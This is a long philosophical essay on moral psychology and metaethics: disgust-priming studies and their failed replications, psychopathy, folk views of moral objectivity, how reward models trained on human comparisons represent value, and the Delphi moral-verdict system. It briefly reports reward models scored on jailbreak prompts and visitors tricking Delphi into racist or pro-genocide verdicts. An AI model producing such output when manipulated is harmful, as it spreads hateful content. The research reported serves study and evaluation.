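It is hard to change how someone feels about an act without changing what she believes about it. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, solved this problem with hypnosis. They told 64 highly hypnotizable people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and to forget the instruction. For half of the groups the word was "take", and for the other half it was "often". Participants then read about six acts, including bribery, shoplifting and sex between second cousins. The same congressman might "take bribes" in one version and be "often bribed" in the other. Participants rated how wrong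 each act was on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average wrongness rating was 73.9 with the disgusting word and 64.7 without it. But the effect varied widely between stories. The rating for the cousins rose from 43 to 68, while the rating for a man who ate his dead dog stayed at about 65. Only the increases for the cousins and the bribery were statistically significant on their own.

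In a second experiment with 63 people in the analysis, the averages were 73.4 and 69.6, a difference that was significant on one statistical test but not another. Wheatley and Haidt also added a story about Dan, a student who chooses discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Dan's action got an average wrongness rating of 2.7 without the disgusting word and 14.0 with it. Some people invented reasons, such as "It just seems like he's up to something."

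Dan's case is the closest these experiments come to the projectivist's story, because the participants could find nothing wrong in what he did. But a rating of 14 is close to the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale. The feeling made some people suspicious of Dan, but most of them probably didn't condemn him.

Wheatley and Haidt said their findings illustrated Hume's line that reason is the slave of the passions. But that line is about what moves people to act, so Hume's remarks about gilding and staining would have been a better match.

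Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) tried other sources of disgust. They released a foul smell near some participants and sat others at a filthy desk. In further studies, they asked people to write about something disgusting or showed them a film scene of a drug addict searching a filthy toilet. The smell made people's judgements harsher overall. The other methods did so only in people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

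*Scents of right and wrong* describes a theory that would explain such results. People sometimes mistake their current mood for a reaction to whatever they are judging, especially when they haven't noticed where the mood came from. This is close to what projectivists mean by reading a feeling into an act.

### Pooling the results

Landy and Goodwin collected 51 studies with 5,102 participants, 20 of them unpublished. They measured each effect by *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings around the average. If ratings typically differ from the average by 20 points, a *d* of 0.5 is a difference of 10 points. Here are their figures for some of the best-known studies:

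| Study | Source of disgust | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, experiment 1 | Hypnosis | 45 | 0.53 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, experiment 2 | Hypnosis | 63 | 0.25 |
| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, study 1 | Foul smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, study 2 | Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, study 3 | Writing about something disgusting | 69 | 0.04 |
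| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, study 4 | Film scene | 133 | 0.27 |
| Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) | Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

Across the 50 studies that tested amplification, the average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. On a 100-point scale with a typical standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 2 points. The effect accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgements. A simple experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

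The published studies had an average effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, so journals can make an effect look larger than it is. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical method to estimate what was missing from the published literature, the effect disappeared (−0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10). Such corrections involve guesswork about unseen studies, but the unpublished studies that Landy and Goodwin did find also averaged close to zero.

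Even 0.11 may be too high, because someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and someone who watches the film may disapprove of the addict. If so, the experiments didn't separate disgust from disapproval as well as the researchers hoped.

The evidence for moralization, which matters more to projectivists, was slightly stronger. The average effect across 13 studies was 0.21, but the unpublished studies again showed no significant effect.

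### Larger replications

Landy and Goodwin had found the largest effects with tastes and smells, most strikingly in the bitter-drink experiment. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, repeated that experiment in many laboratories, with more than 1,100 people instead of the original 57. They gave people a bitter, neutral or sweet drink and asked them to judge six stories. *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, in FORRT's replication database, lists this as a failed replication. Every confidence interval included zero, some effects went in the wrong direction, and the statistical tests favoured the view that the drink makes no difference.

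Another well-known result failed to replicate. A team that included Schnall had reported that people who washed their hands after watching the disgusting film judged wrongs less harshly, with a *d* of 0.85 in 43 people. Johnson and colleagues repeated the study in 2014 with 126 people and found a *d* of −0.02. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior? (2020)* reports similar failures for the related claim that disgust makes people behave less ethically, with no effect found in three studies of 1,239 participants in total.

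Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, asked people to judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly. This result is a problem for theories that give disgust a special role, but projectivists can accept that people also project other kinds of discomfort onto acts.

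People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. But the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may notice dog mess and bad hygiene more, and so feel disgust more often. Political conservatism could also explain part of the correlation, since it is correlated with both disgust and, in some circumstances, a preference for harsher punishment.

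### Stray feelings and Jane's feelings

These results weaken the claim that passing disgust has much influence on moral judgement. They count less against projectivism, because Jane's disapproval when she hears the cat howl is a response to what the youths are doing. Hume thought that people learn to discount feelings that have nothing to do with the case, as Clara does when she sets aside her losses to judge Daniel's character. So he could have predicted that a bitter drink would have little effect on how people judge a bribe.

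But projectivists can't explain every failed study by saying that the participants discounted the feeling. Schnall and her colleagues suggested that one of their studies had failed because the disgusting substance was too obviously the source of the feeling. Landy and Goodwin reply that unless someone says in advance how much disgust is too much, no result could count against the theory. And if stray feelings are poor evidence, projectivists still have to show that Jane's disapproval causes her judgement. The cat's pain might instead lead her to judge that the act is wrong, and that judgement might cause her disapproval.

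A study by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman, which Landy and Goodwin describe, examined feelings about the acts themselves. Participants read stories in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than the strength of their disgust or sympathy did. This result fits Millican's picture of Hume, in which moral verdicts depend mostly on reasoning and feeling supplies a basic preference for people's welfare. It fits less well with the idea that people simply read their strongest feeling into the act.

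Prinz argues in *Naturalizing Metaethics* that psychology can illuminate all the core questions of metaethics, including those about expressivism and error theory. The disgust experiments show that this help can be quite indirect. Even if nobody's moral judgements depended on emotion, people could still use "wrong" to express attitudes they reach by thinking about harm. Zangwill (1990) argues in *Quasi-quasi-realism* that even Blackburn's projectivism explains what people are doing when they moralise and doesn't try to reduce the meaning of moral words to something else. Failed replications can therefore count against a projectivist's account of moral psychology without refuting an expressivist's account of meaning.

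### Psychopathy and brain damage

If moral judgement depends on feeling, people with severely reduced feelings should have trouble with it. Psychopaths typically show little guilt or concern for others, but they can say that stealing is wrong. They resemble the tax cheat who sincerely calls cheating wrong but feels no reluctance to cheat.

Most people, including young children, distinguish moral rules from conventions. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would still be wrong. In 1995, James Blair reported that psychopaths in secure hospitals largely failed to draw this distinction. Joyce notes that some philosophers have doubts about the distinction itself but accept that psychopaths perform differently on the test.

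This difference has at least three explanations. A sentimentalist can say that psychopaths don't understand moral wrongness because they don't feel what other people feel about victims. Michael Smith argued that someone with no motivation to avoid wrongdoing lacks full mastery of "wrong", just as a colour-blind person can learn to call ripe tomatoes red but may never fully grasp what "red" means. Jeanette Kennett gave a more rationalist explanation, that psychopaths lack the concept of duty because they understand ends and reasons poorly.

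The finding is also less secure than it once seemed. Psychopaths in Blair's study tended to treat even conventional offences as serious, possibly because they wanted to make a good impression. In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked prisoners to sort a list of acts, telling them in advance that most people would call exactly half of the acts wrong even without a rule against them. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others. This suggests that they know what other people count as morally wrong. But they could know this without judging the acts wrong themselves, just as an anthropologist can predict the islanders' verdicts without sharing them.

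Damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes can also blunt people's emotions, often in adults who had normal moral lives before. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with such damage. In one, people hiding from soldiers will all die unless someone smothers a crying baby. The patients were more willing than others to approve of such acts, but their answers to many other moral questions were normal. Feelings therefore seem to influence some hard moral judgements, although people can make many others without strong feelings. But these injuries also affect decision-making in general, so the loss of feeling may not be the only cause of the patients' unusual answers.

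Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that such patients can sincerely judge that an act is wrong without being motivated at all. If she is right, they are a counterexample to the strong premise in Hume's argument from motivation, and a problem for expressivists who think a moral judgement is itself a motivating attitude. An expressivist could reply that the patients now only repeat what they learned before their injuries. This reply would need evidence other than their lack of motivation, as would a Humean's reply about the tax cheat.

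A projectivist could accept that the patients make real moral judgements. Perhaps people need feelings to learn what wrongness is but can later apply the concept without them, much as someone who goes blind can still know that blood is red. Studies of people injured as adults can't easily rule this out. Studying people whose injuries to the same part of the brain happened in early childhood would be a better test, but such people are rare.

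### Do people treat morality as objective?

Projectivists also say that wrongness seems to people like an objective feature of acts. Shaun Nichols and Trisha Folds-Bennett reported in 2003 that young children think whether something is good depends less on people's preferences than whether it is yummy or fun. In 2007, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked adults whether one side must be mistaken when someone disagreed with them. The adults treated moral claims more like factual claims than like matters of taste, but they were much more willing to say that someone must be mistaken about robbery than about abortion.

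Answers to questions like this are hard to interpret. Someone who says that neither side need be mistaken may just be unsure who is right, or may not want to seem intolerant. In 2020, Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright explained the options to participants more carefully and used several kinds of question. Most of the answers now went against the view that there are objective moral truths. In a separate study, they found that most participants nevertheless took moral sentences to be capable of being true or false, and not mere expressions of attitudes.

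If these findings are right, many people's own theory of morality is closer to subjectivism or relativism than to realism or expressivism. This threatens error theory most, because error theory needs ordinary moral talk to involve a commitment to objective demands. Expressivists can reply that people are often bad at describing how their own words work. English speakers know when to say "a dog" and when to say "the dog", but few can state the rule. This reply is reasonable, but it equally weakens the evidence from opinions that favour expressivism.

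Joyce objected instead that even the studies that came closest to testing projectivism measured what people believe, not how morality appears to them. His example is a man who fears spiders. Therapy has convinced him that the spiders in his house are harmless, but when he finds one in the bathtub, he can't shake the thought that it is dangerous. Similarly, a student may tick "morality is a matter of opinion" on a questionnaire, then see someone hurting a cat and have the impression that the act is wrong whatever anyone thinks. To test this part of projectivism, experimenters would have to find out about that impression before she has time to think about it, and without suggesting how to describe it.

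## What a reward model trained on human comparisons represents

To train a reward model to score a chatbot's answers, engineers also collect people's judgements, usually by showing a rater two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Suppose that Rosa, the cleaner who took £200 from her employer's desk, asks a chatbot what she should do, and the reward model scores "Own up and offer to pay it back" above "Say nothing". Realists, subjectivists and expressivists can agree about how the engineers got these scores, but they disagree about how the scores relate to what Rosa ought to do.

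### From comparisons to a score

The method became well known through *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Raters watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and either chose the better one, called them equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) mentions a system that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand such judgements. The method is attractive because people can recognise a backflip far more easily than they can do one. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, credits the version for language models to this work and to later papers by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022).

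The training has two stages. In the first, engineers take a language model and change its final part so that it outputs a single number instead of text. They interpret the numbers with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The 2017 paper compared this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match how often raters chose each answer, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. In the second stage, the engineers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model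 scores highly.

This is still normal practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry version the canonical reward model, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the two stages as the standard approach. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also trains a newer kind of reward model, which writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. Some developers use language models in place of human raters, but *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that these models are meant to simulate human judgements.

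### The arithmetic of one pair

If p is the share of raters who choose A, the formula implies that the gap between the scores is:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here are the gaps for five pairs of answers, if the model fits each pair exactly:

| The two answers | Share choosing A | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters think A gives better advice | 80% | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Nobody cares which answer the chatbot gives, so raters pick at random | 50% | 0 |
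| Half the raters are firmly for A and half are firmly for B | 50% | 0 |
| A is slightly more polite than B | 95% | ln 19 ≈ 2.94 |
| B encourages something that many raters, but not all, consider a terrible wrong | 60% | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |

A gap of zero can mean that nobody minds or that people are bitterly divided. The gap for politeness is about seven times as large as the gap for the terrible wrong, because nearly everyone agrees about politeness. So the gap is a poor guide to importance, which Michael Smith distinguished from certainty. It doesn't exactly measure certainty either, since sixty raters who are sure of A and forty who are sure of B produce the same gap of 0.41 as a hundred raters who all lean slightly towards A.

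The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose more consistently when they see a bigger difference between the options. But we can't tell from the choices how much of a gap between two scores comes from strong preferences and how much from steady choosing. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains that if raters cared twice as much and also chose twice as erratically, the predicted choices would stay the same. Engineers can collect other evidence of how strong a preference is, and *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to train on it.

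The scores also have no natural zero. If "Own up" scores 3 and "Say nothing" scores 1.61, the gap is 1.39. Adding 100 to both leaves the gap, and so the model's predictions, unchanged. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets the zero by making the scores sum to zero, so a negative score only means "below average". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that for chatbots, the zero is arbitrary for each question separately.

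Comparisons can show that raters think one answer is worse than another, but not whether they think either answer is wrong. Someone can rank ten burglaries, or ten charities, from best to worst without saying whether any of them is acceptable. To find that out, engineers would have to ask raters a different question, such as whether an answer is acceptable.

### Raters who disagree

Raters differ in their incomes, their moral views and how they read the instructions, but the reward model usually receives only the question and the answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". They prove that with hidden context, the standard training method ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the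 average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn at random.

Suppose the chatbot could tell Rosa to own up, to put the money back secretly, or to say nothing. Sixty per cent of raters rank the answers in that order. The other 40 per cent think she would lose the job if she owned up, so they rank putting the money back first, saying nothing second and owning up last.

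| Answer | Against "Own up" | Against "Put it back" | Against "Say nothing" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own up | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Put it back | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Say nothing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Put it back" gets the highest score, although most raters think Rosa should own up. If the engineers had left out "Say nothing", which nobody ranked first, "Own up" would have won. The majority could also get their way if they all falsely claimed to prefer "Say nothing" to "Put it back". The averages would then be 60% for "Own up", 50% for "Say nothing" and 40% for "Put it back". Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

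*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the engineers meant to choose one. It notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head, as "Own up" does here.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the majority's preference prevails but perhaps shouldn't. A company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms the students who needed to know about them.

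Suppose that reading about the grants lowers the benefit by 1 unit for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by 50 units for each of the others. The average effect is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2, but 80% of users choose the answer without the information, so that answer scores ln 4 higher. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, the average effect would be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and users would make the same choices. This is why Siththaranjan and colleagues could prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also proved that if hidden context affects all the answers in a similar way, the standard method usually ranks them by average benefit.

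Giving little weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage, because some people with extreme preferences are fanatics. Engineers who want to count the poorer students' strong preferences but ignore those of fanatics have to make a moral judgement that they can't get from the comparisons.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

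| Trained on | How often the harmful answer scored higher | How often the model picked the more helpful answer to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Such a model can detect disagreement among raters that doesn't show up in a single pair of answers. An answer that half the raters love and half hate will win about half its comparisons, whether the other answers are good or bad, while a mediocre answer will beat the bad ones and lose to the good ones. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the range, one of these models ranked the harmful answer higher in only 13.4% of the tests and was nearly as good at judging helpfulness.

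### What each view implies about the score

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, contrast a "moral microscope", which would detect moral properties people have missed, with something like a weather model, which would predict the moral judgements people will make. A realist engineer can hope to build the first, but an antirealist can expect to build only the second. The predictive model is possible on either view, because people make moral judgements whether or not there are moral properties. A reward model trained on comparisons is clearly a predictive model of this kind, but it remains an open question whether it could also detect moral properties.

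The table below applies each view's account of moral sentences to reward models. These applications are inferences, and a defender of one of the views might apply it differently.

| View | What a rater does who calls one answer morally better | What a higher score then is |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | States a belief that may be mistaken | Evidence of a moral fact, if raters are good judges |
| Subjectivism | Reports approval | Possibly a measurement of the moral fact itself |
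| Error theory | States a false belief | A prediction of other people's errors |
| Expressivism | Expresses approval | A description of attitudes, which leaves open what to approve of |

If realism is true, training a reward model is a little like estimating the weight of an ox from a crowd's guesses. More guesses help if some are too high and others too low, but not if everyone makes the same mistake. When the raters split evenly, one side may be right, but the score of zero doesn't show which. *The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that realism would turn alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act on the right values, into a problem of estimating moral facts. But it objects that realism provides no method for deriving correct values from data about behaviour, and that realists disagree widely about what those values are.

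A survey of attitudes seems to suit subjectivists, but they still have to say whose approval makes an answer right. If "right" means "approved of by me", a pooled score doesn't measure what any particular speaker means. If it means "approved of by most people", the score gives the wrong result in Rosa's case, where most raters prefer "Own up" but "Put it back" scores higher. A subjectivist could say that the right answer is the one with the highest Borda count among the raters, but it is hard to believe that anyone means this by "right".

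Someone who thinks "right" refers to what people would approve of from Hume's general point of view would object instead that the well-off students judged the Pell Grant answers only from their own position. On this view, their choices therefore measured something more like private dislike.

For an expressivist, "80% of raters prefer this answer" is an ordinary factual claim. An engineer who accepts it and adds that the answer is good is expressing her own approval. She could accept the same claim and disapprove of the answer. When engineers train the reward model, its scores are like the record kept by Anscombe's detective, because the engineers correct the scores when they don't match the raters' choices. When they train the chatbot, the scores are like the shopper's list, because the engineers correct the chatbot when its answers don't score highly. The engineers don't have to use the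 scores this way, and could even train a chatbot to get the lowest possible scores with the same reward model.

In a related point about responsibility, *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) describes the ethics of present AI systems as an extension of their designers' ethics, because engineers decide which values to train into them and how. This is compatible with any of the four views. Expressivists can say that the designers' decision expresses an attitude, and realists can add that the decision may be mistaken.

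All of this assumes that raters are making moral judgements. But a rater who follows instructions to pick the more helpful answer may have no moral view about it, or may be guessing what the company wants. She would then be like Ayer's anthropologist, who uses "wrong" only to report what other people condemn. An expressivist would have to know what raters were doing before saying which attitude, if any, the scores describe.

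### Could the score track goodness anyway?

An expressivist can accept that reward models could track goodness. Gibbard argued that anyone who plans coherently is committed to the view that some natural property is what makes an act the thing to do. A quasi-realist could extend this argument to reward models. Suppose that raters reliably choose the answer that would lead to less suffering, and that the reward model's scores come to vary with suffering. Someone who always plans to reduce suffering can then say that the scores track goodness, and a quasi-realist who shares that plan can agree. In Price's terms, the scores would e-represent the property that they think constitutes goodness.

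Engineers can easily be wrong about what the scores vary with. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), longer answers tend to get higher scores because they are more likely to contain something the rater wanted. If the answers that reduce suffering are also longer, engineers may think the scores vary with suffering when they mostly vary with length. They can check by comparing the scores of a short, kind answer and a long, cruel one.

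But such a test can only show which natural property the scores track. If they track the reduction of suffering, someone who plans to respect people's rights even when this causes more suffering will deny that they track goodness, and no further test of the reward model will settle that disagreement. Raters from Earth and Moral Twin Earth could train two models that each perfectly tracked a different natural property. A realist like Boyd can say more about which property "good" refers to, but he would also need evidence from outside the comparisons.

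### Better, worse and wrong

Some moral words may be a better match for a reward than others. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, sort such words into four main groups and ask which of them fit the parts of a system trained to maximise a reward:

| Group | Examples | Does it fit a reward? | Does it fit an action or a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | Right, wrong, required | No | Yes |
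| Evaluative | Good, bad, better | Yes | Yes |
| Fittingness | Justified, appropriate | No | Yes |
| Reasons | A reason for, a reason against | Yes | No |

A reward can be higher or lower, just as one thing can be better than another or a stronger reason than another. Knoks and Slavkovik think that an action is either right or wrong, without degrees, so they conclude that a reward can't represent rightness. An action can still count as right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward overall. A policy is the system's full set of instructions about what to do in each situation.

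Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that an action is good if its reward is positive and bad if it is negative. This works when engineers write the rewards themselves and choose what zero means. But a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, so its scores can represent only "better" and "worse", not "good" or "bad".

Defining the right action as part of the best policy avoids the problem about zero, but it makes morality very demanding. Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to telling Rosa to own up, repay the money and write a letter of apology. Since only the top-scoring answer counts as right, telling her just to own up and repay the money would be wrong, although many people would call it acceptable. Gibbard's systems of norms could allow both answers.

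Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a single number can represent only one way of being good. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant now but bad for your health, and going for a run is the reverse. Someone who knew only the total score for each couldn't explain the choice between them. Similarly, if you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you have to save a drowning child, the promise still counts for something, which explains why you owe your friend an apology, but a single score for saving the child doesn't show this.

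Knoks and Slavkovik also think that a system needs a separate moral reward before we can call its behaviour moral or immoral. One of their examples is a version of Pac-Man by Noothigattu and colleagues, in which eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points. The researchers wanted Pac-Man to leave ghosts alone, so they derived a second set of rewards from demonstrations of that behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik object that these rewards mix the aim of scoring points with the moral penalty for eating ghosts, so there is no principled basis for calling the resulting policy moral. The same objection seems to apply to a chatbot's reward model that combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one number.

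Knoks and Slavkovik prefer work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give the system a list of rewards, one for each value, which can represent several ways of being good. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank the values in a fixed order, and Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the order should depend on the case. A drowning child's welfare matters more than a dinner promise, but a promise can matter more than someone's welfare when less is at stake.

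### Preferences and values

Several critics argue that preferences are the wrong thing for a reward model to represent, even accurately. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives three reasons not to treat the preferences people reveal in their choices as a guide to what AI systems should do. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, for example because of an addiction. They also have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. People who have lived with injustice may learn to want very little, so a system that satisfied their preferences would continue that injustice. He concludes that engineers can't make an AI ethical just by training it on the choices people already make, since people can be mistaken. His argument relies on the gap between facts and values that many readers find in Hume.

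Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews more recent criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) object to the assumption that a system will act on people's values if it satisfies their preferences. They propose that engineers align a system with norms that suit its job and that the people affected could agree on. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on making the right diagnosis. A model trained on both groups' combined choices may lose this difference.

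Li also describes a well-known gap between what people say they want and what they do. A person may choose something because it is all she can afford, or because she is giving up one value for another. In a study by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. This matters for reward models because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each answer has one fixed score. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit her choices.

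Edelman and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to learn "thick" values, by analogy with thick terms such as "cruel". A rater who only marks one answer as better gives no reason. If she marks it as kinder, or says the other answer would humiliate Rosa, other people can check whether she is right and ask whether kindness should decide the case. This would help with the problem about length, because a rater who praised an answer for its kindness probably wasn't rewarding its length. But people disagree about thick terms too, as the missionary and the islanders might about "brave".

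### Do evolved attitudes deserve to be the target?

Dale and Saad raise a more basic doubt, about where people's values come from. If you learned that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes this belief, the belief could still be true, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, the same applies to moral views, because natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and have children, and there is no reason to expect those attitudes to match the moral truth.

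Suppose raters prefer answers that put their own group first, and that they do so because our ancestors survived by sticking together. A reward model would record this preference accurately. If the debunking argument works, a moral realist has to treat the scores on such questions as unreliable evidence about what is right, and collecting more of them won't help.

Dale and Saad argue that subjectivism and expressivism offer only incomplete protection from this argument. They offer some because, if moral facts depend on attitudes, it may not matter where the attitudes came from. Nobody tries to debunk the rules of etiquette by pointing out that different attitudes would have produced different rules, because everyone accepts that attitudes make them the rules. But suppose that what is wrong depends on what people would condemn after careful reflection on all the facts. Someone who thinks that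 wasting food is always wrong might drop this view on learning how it evolved. On this theory, the evolutionary facts would then be evidence that the view is false.

Dale and Saad think that quasi-realists, who want to keep ordinary talk of moral error and progress, also have to explain why the debunking arguments that threaten realists don't threaten them. Blackburn's account of moral error provides part of an answer. On his account, a person's moral view is mistaken if she would give it up after improving her outlook. Learning where the view came from could be such an improvement, but she has to decide for herself whether it is. Blackburn can therefore take the evolutionary explanation of moral views seriously without concluding from it alone that they are mistaken.

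Debunking arguments are controversial, and some critics say they would undermine too many of our other beliefs. Dale and Saad reply that even an unsound argument can matter if it reasonably makes people less confident in their values. It could also change the behaviour of an AI system that accepted it. They doubt that ordinary feedback from raters would prepare a system for such arguments, since most people have never thought about them and experts disagree. They would rather use the feedback to train the system to ask a human before taking any high-stakes action.

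Dale and Saad also suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. In their example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters show them invented evidence that debunks the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would stop it. They admit that the proposal is less suitable where doing nothing is dangerous, as in motorway driving.

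### Is agreement enough?

One could respond that engineers don't need moral properties. Gabriel points out that, in practice, people can only align an AI with beliefs about value, whether or not anything in the world makes those beliefs true. He therefore thinks the debate between realists and their opponents has "limited significance" for alignment. Shared values help people cooperate and settle conflicts, so there are good reasons to build systems that respect them. Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral views could endorse, without having to identify the true moral theory first.

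Much of this seems right. A realist and an expressivist who work for the same company can agree that its chatbot shouldn't help people steal, and they can train it that way without discussing what "wrong" means. An expressivist can put Gabriel's point in terms of attitudes instead of beliefs and compare the case to Stevenson's wage dispute.

The defence works less well when people disagree. The engineers then need a rule for combining people's views, and Rosa's case shows that different rules can give different answers. Gabriel wants the rule to be fair, but "fair" is a moral word too. A realist will ask whether the rule really is fair. An expressivist will say that people who call it fair are expressing their support for it, which those who lose under it may not share.

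Raters can also agree on something terrible. In Petra's town, where everyone likes kicking dogs, raters would all prefer the answer that recommends it. Their choices would fit the Bradley-Terry formula very well, and because they are unanimous, training would widen the gap between the two answers' scores without limit unless the engineers added a penalty for large scores. A realist and Blackburn would both call the town mistaken, but neither could have learned this from the scores.

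## Machines that give moral verdicts

Engineers normally use a reward model's scores only in training, and users never see them. Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, gave moral verdicts in words to anyone who typed in an action. It answered "It's good" to "helping a friend" and "It's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". Expressivists think these words express an attitude when a person uses them, but it is unclear whether they express any when they come from Delphi.

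### How Delphi learned

To build Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) took a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million examples, each pairing a situation with a verdict. Most of the examples come from an earlier dataset, for which crowdworkers read posts from sources such as Reddit's *Am I the Asshole?* forum and wrote rules like "It's rude to run the blender at 5am".

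That dataset has 292,000 rules, but the researchers turned them into about 1.45 million examples by adding details, rephrasing actions as questions and reversing verdicts. For instance, they changed "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi had to reject. So Delphi learned from far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements.

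Delphi's best-known score is 92.8%. This is the average of two results, each of which shows how often a majority of three crowdworkers found Delphi's wording plausible. The researchers also checked its answers automatically against examples they had kept out of the training:

| Task | Delphi | GPT-3, shown 30 examples | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action good, bad or up to the person? | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
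| Is the action bad or not? | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Is this moral statement acceptable? | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |

About two thirds of Delphi's errors in the first task disappear in the second, so they were confusions between "good" and "up to the person". The 98% probably overstates Delphi's accuracy, because reversing a sensible rule often produces an absurd one.

These scores are now out of date. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no special training on the paper's examples. The comparison partly measures how familiar each system was with one group of crowdworkers and one style of question. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400, so its underlying language model had apparently already learned a good deal.

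### Where it failed

Visitors to the website soon found strange verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labelled spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's own children as wasteful, but spending $15 million as okay. Visitors also got Delphi to produce verdicts that were racist, sexist or in favour of genocide. The website carried a disclaimer within days.

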